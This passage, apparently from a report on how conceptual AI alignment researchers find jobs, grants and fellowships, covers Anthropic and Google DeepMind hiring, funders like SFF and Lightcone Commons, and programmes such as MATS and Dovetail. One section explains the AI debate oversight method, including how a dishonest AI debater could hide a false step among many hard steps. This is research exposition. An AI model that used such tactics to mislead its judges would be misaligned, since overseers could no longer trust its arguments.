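Universities employ a few more. In June 2026, two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment posted *PSA*, a short list of those trying directly to align superintelligent AI. It included the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, and "some scattered people who work at universities or independently". One commenter objected that a few hundred people do direct alignment work if research on current models counts. Even on that broader count, few would be philosophers. An academic with a permanent post in a philosophy or computer science department has more job security than FHI gave, but has to fit alignment research around teaching and whatever else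 the department values.

AI companies have been hiring philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind. In July 2026 it added Harvey Lederman, on leave from the University of Texas, who was joining Anthropic "to work on alignment and character" and planned to go on teaching at New York University. A week earlier, University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers.

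Some of the people listed may not work on conceptual alignment. Philosophers at AI companies also work on ethics, policy and AI welfare, and the list mostly gives employers rather than duties. Still, nine or ten people at two companies is a lot for a field this small.

### Showing ability without proofs

Conceptual researchers mostly have their writing to show an employer, whereas a mathematician can show a theorem and an empirical researcher can show an experiment. Carlsmith, for example, has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and first worked for Open Philanthropy as a trial employee, on a project about the effects of its funding for cage-free egg campaigns. The topic was unrelated to AI, but a trial like this shows whether somebody can reason carefully about an unfamiliar question.

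Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the beginning of 2019, so the funder itself employed a conceptual researcher for almost seven years. His staff page, *Joe Carlsmith*, gives his title as senior research analyst and lists work on scheming, existential risk from power-seeking AI and the computing capacity of the brain. He also wrote essays for his own website, mostly outside working hours.

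His team at Open Philanthropy wanted a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the staff to be able to follow the argument in such reports, and either be persuaded or point to where it goes wrong. The team knew most readers wouldn't do this, but thought its own reasoning would be better if they could. This test is sensible but much weaker than checking a proof, because two careful readers can disagree for years about whether an argument has gone wrong.

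FHI took longer to test its researchers. Bostrom looked for "brainpower especially" and a willingness to work where no method was established, then used a two- or three-year contract to see whether he had chosen well. Google DeepMind's safety team asks applicants for one plain paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want to join, then holds several rounds of interviews. A long public record of essays must help with any of these employers, but it takes years to build, so hiring favours people who already have a salary, a grant or a lot of spare time.

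### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Anthropic hired Carlsmith in late 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude and the constitution, or spec, that describes how Claude should behave. Askell, whom The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* calls the company's resident philosopher, does similar work. According to Moneywise, Carlsmith, Askell, other employees and several Claude models wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

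In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith explained why he took the job. He thought it might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well, and that his background made him an unusually good fit. He had been writing about AI companies from a distance, and wanted to see what his ideas about alignment would look like in practice and to work with the people most likely to carry them out.

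His first argument against was that the work itself might not help much, because most of the existential risk from misalignment may come from AIs that disobey their spec. Writing "do not take over the world" into a spec is easy, and the hard part is building a system that obeys it. Carlsmith gives this argument some weight, but he replies that a model could also cause a catastrophe while obeying a badly written spec, like King Midas getting exactly what he asked for, and that many cases fall somewhere between obeying and disobeying. A spec's content may also affect how well training instils it, and it matters for other dangers, such as people misusing AI to seize power. These replies show that the work is worth doing, but not that it addresses the central problem.

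His other doubts were about the employer:

| Objection to joining | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic may do more harm than good by speeding up the race | Probably net positive, though he is less sure than he'd like; his own work there could be good either way |
| The priority should be restraining AI development, which is best done from outside | Restraint is extremely important, but someone also has to learn how to make the systems safe, and companies can support restraint |
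| Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent | A real concern, which he mostly accepts as a cost |
| He will be less free to speak | He agreed terms in advance and would treat a failure here as a strong reason to leave |
| Colleagues and money will change his views | He will keep in touch with people who disagree, and stay financially able to leave |
| His joining will look like an endorsement | He published his disagreements with the company |

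He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's whole future at 10 percent or more, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody. He also thought that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow anyone to build superintelligence with present knowledge. His case for joining Anthropic therefore depends on the actual world being less careful than that, and on the company being better than what would replace it.

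Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest on company shares. One asked why someone who helps to shape and assess Claude should stand to lose a fortune if he concluded it was unsafe to deploy. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of his own shares hardly affected his decisions, and another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to take the equity for now, citing the money he could donate, his own freedom and security, and the possibility of having children, and said he might give it up later. His answer is honest, but the worry remains because the shares would already be influencing him when he decided whether to give them up.

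### Theory at Google DeepMind

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe two lines of theoretical work in Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. One, called Causal Alignment, is close to agent foundations. It studies what an observer can learn about an agent's beliefs and goals from experiments on its behaviour. The team proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that an observer can recover this model from what the agent does.

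Roughly, the method lets the agent bet. Suppose it can choose between two goals, one achieved if a door opens at least six times in ten and the other if the door opens less often. A competent agent's choice shows which outcome it expects. By varying the six-in-ten threshold, an observer can estimate how likely the agent thinks the door is to open without examining the agent's internals.

The second line of research is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. However, a dishonest debater can break a claim into so many difficult steps that the opponent can't find the false one. In the team's "prover-estimator" version, the opponent instead gives a probability for each step. If there are 100 independent steps and each gets 99%, the chance that all hold is only 37%. The dishonest debater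 must then say which probability is unreasonable, but can't, because the flaw is hidden from both sides.

A commenter on *PSA* questioned whether debate belongs on a list of work on superintelligence, because debate produces a reward for training, and a system trained on good rewards could still end up with the wrong goals. Most of the team's effort on debate now goes to empirical work, which was still unpublished in July.

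The team's priorities have moved the same way. Shah and Farquhar write that it used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and avoided the immediate priorities of Gemini, Google's main model. It now works closely with the Gemini teams on part of its alignment research. The team reasons that today's models probably resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so progress on them should carry over. It also thinks that if timelines are short, near-future Gemini models are the ones that need aligning.

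Researchers need engineering skills to get a job on Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe a general role of "member of technical staff" and say that a researcher has to be "a fairly skilled engineer". Candidates may use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects most of those who don't to fail. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advertisement for London, asks for three years' experience in software or machine learning. The US version offers $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus equity. Coding agents may help philosophers meet the engineering requirement, but they don't remove it. One commenter on the Daily Nous list, close to finishing a PhD in AI ethics and governance, reported that most openings at AI companies asked for hands-on programming.

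### Influence and independence

Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warned of "a big risk of ethics-washing" when AI companies hire philosophers, in a remark that Moneywise quotes from Wired. He meant that the hiring may improve a company's image whether or not it changes anything. A less obvious danger for conceptual research is that a company steers its philosophers towards questions about its own products. A philosopher hired to improve Claude's constitution has more reason to ask what Claude should value than whether anyone should be training Claude. Google DeepMind's turn towards Gemini shows that priorities can shift like this even in a team that had deliberately avoided it. The team's leaders give serious reasons for the change, and think their earlier focus on future systems made them late to some useful work. But those reasons are also convenient for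 Google, and it's hard to tell from outside how much that matters.

Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there, and can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. By the end of January 2026, he had posted a talk on how human-like safe AI should be and an essay on building AIs that do human-like philosophy. Both topics are close to his job, though he had been writing about similar ones before he took it.

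The best argument for working at a company is that outsiders can't answer some conceptual questions well. A theory of how a spec shapes a model's motives needs evidence about how the model was trained, and companies don't publish all of that. Farquhar and Shah say that access to frontier models, information about how they were made, and large amounts of computing power allows research that would be hard to do elsewhere. A philosopher inside a company can also change a document that governs a model with millions of users, which a report from Oxford couldn't do directly.

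This argument is much weaker for work that needs no access, such as a definition of corrigibility or a proof about agents in general. Farquhar and Shah acknowledge that some of their own project ideas are better done outside, and the team has advised more than 70 pieces of external research in two years. Most of those outside researchers have to be paid by someone else. Resolution, the nonprofit that began hiring theorists in 2026, chose to stay outside the companies. But for most of the time since FHI closed, conceptual researchers who wanted both independence and a secure salary had very few places to apply.

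## Living on grants and donations: Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and others

In August 2024 Abram Demski, one of the researchers who left when MIRI closed its agent foundations team, had been out of a job for a little over a month. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had lost much of his research time that year, first to MIRI's discussions about the team's future and then to grant applications and a job search. He hadn't secured any funding yet and, for his own sanity, was mostly taking a break from worrying about it. He had also opened a Patreon page, where supporters could pledge monthly payments.

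Demski decided to continue the same research, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main subject was still tiling, which he also described more broadly as the question of when one intelligence can trust another, whether a person trusting an AI or an AI trusting its successor. In both cases nobody can predict in detail what a cleverer system will do, so trust has to rest on general grounds, such as an understanding of the system's goals. He did want to work less secretly, because secret work at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out and he thought the lack of feedback slowed it down. He planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public, which also makes sense for someone living on donations because it lets donors judge the work.

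The highest tier on Demski's Patreon page was $50 a month. At that price, 200 supporters would bring in $120,000 a year. If Patreon and the card companies kept about a tenth, $108,000 would be left, and a self-employed American would owe roughly $15,000 of that in Social Security and Medicare taxes. Demski would then have had about $93,000 a year before income tax and health insurance. Two hundred supporters would also equal nearly a fifth of the field, which McAleese's 2025 count put at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, including policy organisations.

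Readers told Demski to aim higher. One person quickly took a new $500-a-month tier, and a commenter asked for a $10,000-a-month option, reasoning that people sometimes choose one if it exists. Twenty donors at $500, or one at $10,000, would produce the same $120,000 a year. Twenty donors are easier to find than 200, but losing one would cut the income by 5% instead of 0.5%. Demski didn't expect Patreon to become his main source of money, though he would have liked it to. He would rather be paid by people who already thought his work was good than regularly justify it in grant applications.

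### Where the former MIRI researchers found money

When MIRI (2024) announced the team's departure in its June newsletter, a reader asked how Demski, Scott Garrabrant and the others would make a living. The answer is public for Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $103,000 for Eisenstat's research in 2024 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024) and $593,000 in 2025 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). If a researcher costs $300,000 a year with support staff and overheads, the second grant would cover about two years of one person's work.

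Two charities, one of them MIRI, were to receive this money on Eisenstat's behalf. In 2024, MIRI had considered acting as fiscal sponsor for the whole team and decided against it, but it seems to have done something close to that for Eisenstat. Two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were also among the six people who evaluated applications on SFF's main track in 2025. That track contributed $251,000 of Eisenstat's total, but the announcement doesn't break the figure down by evaluator, so all of it could have come from the other four.

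Neither Demski nor Garrabrant is named in either year's list. That is weak evidence about their incomes, because the lists name projects, which may pay several people, and private donors don't have to publish anything. MATS lists Demski as an independent researcher and one of its mentors. He has also written an exposition of Eisenstat's theory of how concepts form, so some of their collaboration has continued without the shared employer.

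### From application to payment

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has made the largest recent grants to theorists, counting only grants whose amounts are public, and it explains its procedure in detail. An independent researcher must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying, because SFF pays charities and companies rather than individuals. Sponsors usually keep a percentage of the money.

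Each application is also a request for a Speculation Grant, an advance that trusted individuals called speculators can approve at any time of year. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, and the advance guarantees them a place in the main round. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received an advance, but the share among all applications was lower because most of those without one were never evaluated.

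In the main round, a panel of evaluators, called recommenders, skims every eligible application and studies some of them. Each recommender estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, and how fast that value falls as the applicant gets more. Software then allocates a simulated budget one dollar at a time, always to the applicant for whom the next dollar is worth most. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to a theorist at 1.0, falling by 0.01 with every $1,000, and the first dollar to a charity at 0.8, falling by 0.002 with every $1,000. With a budget of $200,000, the theorist would get $50,000 and the charity $150,000, because the next dollar would then be worth 0.5 to either. Tallinn decides in a similar way how much to rely on each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts.

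SFF designed its system to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everybody mildly likes, which helps theorists a great deal. All of Eisenstat's $103,000 in 2024 came from the three recommenders on a track about AI and freedom. He got nothing from the main track or from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's opinions. In 2016, by contrast, Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's agenda largely by its reviewers' overall view, and their lukewarm reviews left MIRI with fewer jobs.

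References matter at this stage, probably more for theory than for experiments, because few evaluators can check the mathematics themselves. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which announced a 2023 round also funded mainly by Tallinn, described plans for about five evaluators, chosen for their general reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants and referees. A theorist unknown in those networks would be at a disadvantage. The same networks also create conflicts of interest. A reader of a later funding announcement pointed out that many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people allocating the money.

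A full SFF round takes six to eight months. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April. SFF expected to announce results in September and planned to pay by the end of the year. Someone who lost a job at the end of June, as Demski did in 2024, would have missed that deadline. If the 2027 round keeps a similar calendar, the main decision would come more than a year after their last salary payment, with only a Speculation Grant available in the meantime.

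Grantees who want more money have to submit a new application, often to different recommenders, and SFF warns them that past success is no guarantee. The theory grants it recommended most recently were these:

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Paid in advance | Charity receiving the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research | 2024 | $103,000 | $20,000 | MIRI and Ashgro |
| Sam Eisenstat's research | 2025 | $593,000 | $20,000 | MIRI and Ashgro, half each |
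| John Wentworth | 2025 | $258,000 | $200,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | 2025 | $230,000 | $130,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | 2025 | $244,000 | $20,000 | Ashgro |
| CORAL (Vanessa Kosoy's group) | 2025 | $140,000 | $50,000 | Ashgro |

The 2025 rows add up to $1.465 million, about 4.3% of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended that year. Agent foundations made up only 1.3% of the technical field by McAleese's count, which left out people like Wentworth and Lorell, so SFF doesn't seem to have neglected theory relative to the size of the field. The terms were also good, since none of these grants depended on matching donations, whereas MIRI could collect $1.392 million of its $1.607 million only by raising the same amount elsewhere. The weakness is that all the money in the table comes from one man.

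A grant is also worth less than a salary of the same size. If an American researcher earns $100,000 as an employee, the employer pays another $7,650 in payroll tax and might add $9,000 for health insurance and $5,000 for a pension, so an independent researcher needs about $122,000 to be equally well off. If two unpaid months follow each year-long grant, the grant must cover fourteen months, which takes about $142,000. A sponsor that keeps 7% raises this to $153,000. These figures are assumptions, and other countries differ, but a premium of around 50% seems realistic for someone who wants the same standard of living. Even then, the researcher has no notice period, no paid sick leave and no colleagues nearby to check a proof.

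### The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund

For people starting out, smaller grants have been more important. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was one of the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor funds, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to support a researcher living on $100,000 a year for roughly five months. Recipients included Wentworth and Tamsin Leake, the founder of the research group Orthogonal, but the fund also supported many other causes and kinds of work besides theory.

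Most of the LTFF's managers evaluated grants part-time and worked mainly on research, policy or running organisations. They thought full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund and struggle to develop enough conviction to back a promising idea with low status. Agent foundations is probably a good example of such an idea. But part-time managers have other jobs to go back to, which was one reason the fund closed.

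Manifund, a nonprofit with a website for public grant proposals, makes some of its grants through regrantors, who each get a budget and can approve grants without asking a committee. The regranting programme began in 2023 with about a dozen regrantors, who had $50,000 to $400,000 each, according to the Longterm Wiki. An applicant has to convince only one regrantor, and the money can arrive within days. But the grants are small. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are partly estimates, puts Manifund's giving in 2025 at $6 million across 234 grants, an average of about $26,000, or three months' living costs for the same researcher. Coefficient Giving made $400 million in public grants for AI safety that year, mostly to recipients it found itself.

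### One-person agendas with a staff

Some researchers set up an organisation around their own agenda so that they can hire. Vanessa Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which pursues her learning-theoretic agenda. She works with Gergely Szűcs and a mathematician who publishes as Diffractor. If the group had relied only on its 2025 grant from SFF, each of the three would have had less than $47,000 for the year, before costs, so it has also needed funding from Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies. Having four funders makes the group safer, because it can survive the loss of one. But it also means up to four sets of applications and reports, and in a group of two or three people, the mathematicians have to write most of them.

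Orthogonal had less success raising money. Leake announced it in 2023 as a European nonprofit for agent foundations, with several people ready to work full time and several more considering it. It planned to hire researchers if it could afford to, and to run a fellowship in which newcomers could test their fit for the work. The group's main project, QACI, tries to give an AI a mathematically defined goal without anyone having to write human values down as a formula. Roughly, the definition picks out a file that a person once read and the reply that the person then wrote. The AI's goal is to act on the reply the person would have written if the file had contained a different question. This is difficult because the definition must pick out the right file and reply in a mathematical description of the whole world.

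Leake expected significant progress within months to years. SFF gave Orthogonal $55,000 in July 2023, according to the list of SFF grants in the Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*. That is about half a year's pay for one researcher. Orthogonal does not appear in SFF's next two lists, and McAleese counted one full-time equivalent there in 2025. A shortage of money may be why the plans came to so little, since they explicitly depended on funding and $55,000 could not have paid for them. But funders may have doubted QACI, or Leake may have chosen to stay small.

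### Boom, collapse and the 2023 dispute

Orthogonal was also looking for money at a bad time. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, through its philanthropic Future Fund, had promised to give away at least $100 million that year. The money was for all of the fund's causes, but the total was nearly three times what the LTFF gave in its whole existence. People left jobs and started projects because they expected this funding. FTX went bankrupt that November. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that many of the promised grants would probably never be paid, and people who had already received money had to worry that the bankruptcy administrators might demand it back. An organisation with reserves can survive a broken promise of this kind more easily than an individual who has already resigned from a job.

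Before the crash, funders usually complained about a shortage of good applicants. According to an undated statement in *Long-Term Future Fund*, an archived page about the fund, the number of good applications probably limited the fund's impact more than money or managers' time did. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applications when he first served as an SFF recommender in 2021.

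In July 2023 Wentworth wrote, based on what grantmakers had told him, that this had reversed within a month or two. Lightspeed Grants had apparently received far more promising applications than it could pay for, and the LTFF, which was funding him at the time, couldn't afford everything it wanted to support. He concluded that donors who had held back should now give, that paying to train newcomers made less sense for the moment, and that applicants might do better by asking for less.

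Whether a fund is short of people or money depends on its standards as well as on the supply of each. Imagine a fund with $3 million and 100 applicants who each want $50,000. If 40 of them are good enough, the fund spends $2 million, keeps the rest and reports a shortage of people. If 90 are good enough, it needs $4.5 million and reports a shortage of money. Two honest grantmakers with different standards could therefore give opposite answers about the same applications. Both supplies had changed after 2022, because FTX's money was gone and the release of ChatGPT had drawn many more people to the subject.

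Those who still thought a shortage of capable researchers limited the field could argue that most of the new applicants were beginners, and that money can't quickly produce someone able to choose a good problem in agent foundations. Wentworth accepted a version of this argument. In a debate with other commenters, he said he would rather see no funding than large sums from governments that can't tell good alignment research from bad. He expected that such funding would produce many useless projects, and that the typical researcher, who can't recognise good work either, would then set the standards for everybody. He compared this outcome to the parts of psychology in which famous results failed to replicate. He thought alignment would be worse off than cancer research because a clinical trial eventually shows whether a drug works, and alignment has no equivalent test.

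One critic thought this gave existing funders too much credit, because in their experience grantmakers seldom studied the technical details and mostly relied on superficial signs. The critic argued that the number of secure research posts largely determines how much good work a field produces. They cited France, which has unusually many permanent posts in mathematics and, by the critic's count, 13 Fields Medals to the United States' 15, more than four times as many per person. The comparison is suggestive, but France also selects and trains its mathematicians differently, and work in mathematics is easier to judge because mathematicians can check each other's proofs. Another commenter pointed out that an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics with no bearing on real AI systems.

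Wentworth seems to have been right at least that money was short in the years after the crash. Mowshowitz found an abundance of worthy applications in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many of the organisations were outgrowing what the recommenders could support. There is direct evidence for one theorist, Eisenstat, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round*, which lists the grants that would have followed if more money had been available. He would have received another $70,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, and another $130,000 if it had been $10 million larger, which would have more than doubled his grant. None of this shows that large numbers of unknown theorists were waiting for funds, since money can be short for a few established people even when new theorists are scarce.

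The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own totals recovered fairly quickly. It reported $21.29 million for its round in the second half of 2023, including $9.62 million through Lightspeed Grants. It recommended $19.01 million in its 2024 round, and its 2025 total far exceeded the $10–20 million it had forecast.

### Who still funds individuals in late 2026

The LTFF closed in the summer of 2026, when donors expected more money for AI safety than ever before. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for the decision. Other funders now made many grants of the same kind, and the managers thought they could do more good elsewhere. Some of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, also carried the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. A charity must be able to show that its money served a charitable purpose, which is easier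 when the recipient is a charity with its own accounts. The manager who announced the closure had begun to avoid considering some grants because of the trouble they would cause.

About $3.7 million was left. Three quarters was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the old fund takes no more applications. Individual theorists now have these main places to apply:

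| Funder | Can an individual apply? | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Yes | Usually under $150,000 a grant; about $1 million to start with | Always open |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Only with a fiscal sponsor | $20–40 million expected in 2026, across all causes | Main round once a year, advances at any time |
| Lightcone Commons | Yes | $15–25 million expected in the first round | A round every three months |
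| Manifund | Yes | $6 million in 2025 | Sometimes within days |

Manifund also hosted a special round in July 2026. Its *grantmaking.ai* invited applications from individuals without a legal entity and promised decisions 15 days after the priority deadline. Successful applicants had to post public updates every quarter, which is easier for someone running experiments than for someone who has been stuck on one proof for months.

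Lightcone Commons is the most ambitious of the newcomers. Oliver Habryka, a former manager of the LTFF, launched it in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others. It uses the same basic method as SFF, and donors can follow the evaluators' debates before deciding whose judgment to trust. Donors who like the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $9 million to give and another has $1 million, and both want a theorist to receive $100,000, they pay $90,000 and $10,000. If the smaller donor wants the theorist to receive $150,000, that donor pays the last $50,000 alone.

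According to *Lightcone Commons*, applications for the first round were due by 22 August and recommendations by 22 October, after which donors had two months to pay. Applicants would therefore wait at most four months from deadline to payment, compared with up to eight at SFF. Applications stay open, so anyone who misses one round is considered in the next. The platform also imported live applications from the LTFF and Manifund, which spared applicants like Demski some of the form-filling that took up much of his 2024.

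The new money may not suit people who want to stay on one problem for a decade. The Transformative AI Fund's founders believe that the field has plenty of ways to train people but too few organisations able to absorb the donations they expect. They want to back early-stage work, accept that most of it will yield little, and leave established organisations to larger funders. This approach suits a newcomer with an odd idea in learning theory, but it is a poor fit for a theorist who has worked on tiling for years, doesn't want to found an organisation and needs another $150,000 every year. That theorist's most likely sources are still SFF, which requires a sponsor and a new application each time, and Lightcone Commons, whose donors can withdraw before any round.

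## Fellowships as the way in: MATS, PIBBSS, Iliad and Dovetail

Grants and salaried posts in alignment theory mostly go to people someone in the field already knows. Newcomers with a degree in mathematics, physics or philosophy usually start with a fellowship, which is two or three months of paid research with a mentor. MATS, which operates in Berkeley and London, runs the largest programme. PIBBSS, Iliad and Dovetail are much smaller but closer to pure theory.

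Pay has risen quickly. MATS offered $15,000 for twelve weeks in the summer of 2026 and offers $19,200 for the round that starts in January 2027. *Apply by Jun. 7* (Dhan, 2026), posted to a mailing list for discrete mathematicians, advertised $5,000 a month for the autumn round in between. Dovetail raised its rate by 73% between its 2025 and 2026 rounds.

| Programme and round | Length | Pay | Other terms |
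|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | Housing, meals, travel; $12,000 for computing |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | Housing, meals; $8,000 a month for computing |
| MATS, winter 2027 | From 19 January | $19,200 | Housing, food, travel; $24,000 for computing |
| Dovetail, 2024–25 | About 3 months, then extended | $25 an hour | Flexible hours |
| Dovetail, 2025 | 10 weeks, some extended to a year | £36,000 a year pro rata (about £6,900) | Remote; preference for people in the UK |
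| Dovetail, 2026 | 10 weeks | £30 an hour (£12,000 full-time) | Remote; UK residents only |

MATS looks generous beside the others because it also pays for housing. Its computing budget is worth little to somebody who proves theorems.

### A theory place at MATS

MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars in 2024. By 2026 the name had changed to Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, and theory was one of seven tracks. Each track consists of streams, in which one or more mentors take on fellows to work on the mentors' agenda.

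Abram Demski mentors a MATS stream on his main subject, trust between agents. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants, fellows meet him individually for an hour a week and as a group for two, and aim to settle on a topic by the second week. They must know some probability and expected utility theory and be able to read and write proofs. The page describes fit as "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". On a scale of 1 to 10, a candidate with 5 in both skills would score higher (25) than one with 10 in one and 2 in the other (20).

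Other theory streams MATS listed in November 2026 cover the moral status of AI systems, theories of deep learning that borrow from statistical physics, and proof systems an AI could use to show that its output is correct. Simplex and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) take fellows too. MATS listed a stream on singular learning theory in May but no longer listed it in November.

Some of these places involve a lot of engineering, even when the topic would seem suited to a philosopher. One MATS stream is about conceptual reasoning, which means reasoning about questions where argument makes progress but nobody can check the answer. According to *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a large part of the work is building datasets or trying out ways of training models.

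One product of a pure theory place at MATS is a paper by Ali Cataltepe and Vanessa Kosoy on "string machines", listed under *Winter 2024*. These are computations drawn as diagrams, which can build further diagrams while they run. Cataltepe and Kosoy proved conditions under which such a machine finishes in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. MATS lists three citations for the paper. That is weak evidence of its quality, since hardly anybody else works on the subject, but it won't impress an employer who counts citations.

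The best source on how many people get into MATS is its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which analyzes the summer 2026 round. The analysis is unsigned and sits outside MATS's main website, but it uses application records that probably only MATS has. Of 2,203 applicants, 126 received offers (5.7%). Of the 687 who ticked theory as an interest, 229 reached the stage at which mentors choose, mentors ranked 75, and 36 received offers (5.2%).

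The number of real theory places was probably well below 36, because applicants could tick several tracks. Of the 126 offers, 107 went to people who had ticked the empirical track and 19 to everyone else. So at least 17 of the 36 people who had ticked theory had also ticked empirical, and some of them must have joined empirical streams.

In that summer round, a language model screened the first applications and scored those that passed. Mathematicians applying through the empirical track were at a disadvantage because mathematical ability made up only 7% of its composite score. The scoring could also cut their marks for research skill by up to 40% if their experience was far from what the stream wanted. For winter 2027, theory applicants skip the empirical tests. They write two long answers, take a 20-minute reasoning test, and then apply directly to streams, whose mentors may interview them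 or set them work before ranking them.

Rejection is weak evidence about ability. In a companion analysis of several earlier cohorts, MATS (2026) found that all the information in an application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a commercial programming test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how well they then did. MATS encourages people to reapply and regularly accepts applicants who have been rejected several times.

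### Ten weeks at Dovetail

Dovetail works only on agent foundations and seeks only mathematical results. Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood lead a group of roughly four to six others, who range from undergraduates to postdocs. In April, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised the fellowship in its bulletin as open to strong mathematicians with no AI safety experience.

One Dovetail project suggested in 2025 starts from Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's theorem that a controller that observes a system and gains I bits of information about it can reduce the uncertainty about its state by at most I bits more than the best controller acting blindly. For example, if a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, flipping its switch blindly leaves one bit of uncertainty. Someone who looks first gains one bit of information and can make sure the lamp is off, which removes exactly one bit of uncertainty.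 The project is to extend the theorem to many steps, or to replace uncertainty with utility. A utility version would show how much an agent needs to know about the world to achieve a given amount of what it wants.

Another project builds on Google DeepMind's proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world. The proof assumes an agent that can achieve every goal in a certain large set, and the project aims to reach the same conclusion from a more plausible set.

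Dovetail chooses people mostly by talking to them. Candidates have a 20-minute conversation, then an hour-long interview in which they work out possible projects. They spend six to ten hours writing a proposal, for which Dovetail pays £200. This seems a better test for theorists than a reasoning quiz, because choosing a tractable problem is much of the job. It would be hard to do for 687 people.

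Dovetail estimates that people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the ideas relate to the research problems, which leaves about four weeks of a ten-week fellowship for research. Dovetail asks for a write-up at the end but doesn't expect big results.

Dovetail received 14 applications for its first round and accepted three, according to Altair's *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, from early 2025. A fourth fellow carried over from a project Altair had led at AI Safety Camp, a programme for beginners. By mid-February the four had worked about 1,000 hours between them, or roughly six full-time weeks each. They had written four explanations of existing work and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Altair thinks useful progress in agent foundations usually takes longer than three months, whereas an empirical fellow can train a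 small model and write up whatever happens. He also partly blames his own inexperience, since other people have produced comparable results in that time.

### PIBBSS and Iliad

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, began with the idea that alignment researchers can learn from people who study intelligent behaviour in biology, society and other existing systems. Its summer fellowship therefore suits philosophers and scientists whose backgrounds would be unusual in a machine learning group. Kosoy was a mentor in 2026, and exceptional fellows had a chance of further paid work at her research group, CORAL, if it had the money.

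Kosoy had wanted to run her own programme for people who hoped to work on the learning-theoretic agenda. She outlined it in *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship*, but said it wouldn't happen that year for lack of funding and sent applicants to PIBBSS. Sharing a fellowship saves a group of two or three mathematicians a great deal of administration, but another organisation then selects the people they get to meet.

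Iliad started with a conference on mathematical alignment in Berkeley in 2024 and has since added training courses and a fellowship. A conference provides no income, but it lets a mathematician from outside the field spend several days with possible mentors, and knowing people personally helps a lot in getting hired.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts PIBBSS and the Iliad Fellowship in its most competitive group, with MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. It recommends AI Safety Camp and the mentoring programme SPAR for a first research project. The writer admits that the grouping is partly impressionistic. If it is roughly right, many newcomers need to do an earlier, often unpaid, project before they can get a paid fellowship, which favours people with savings or a flexible PhD.

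### What safety teams wanted to hire

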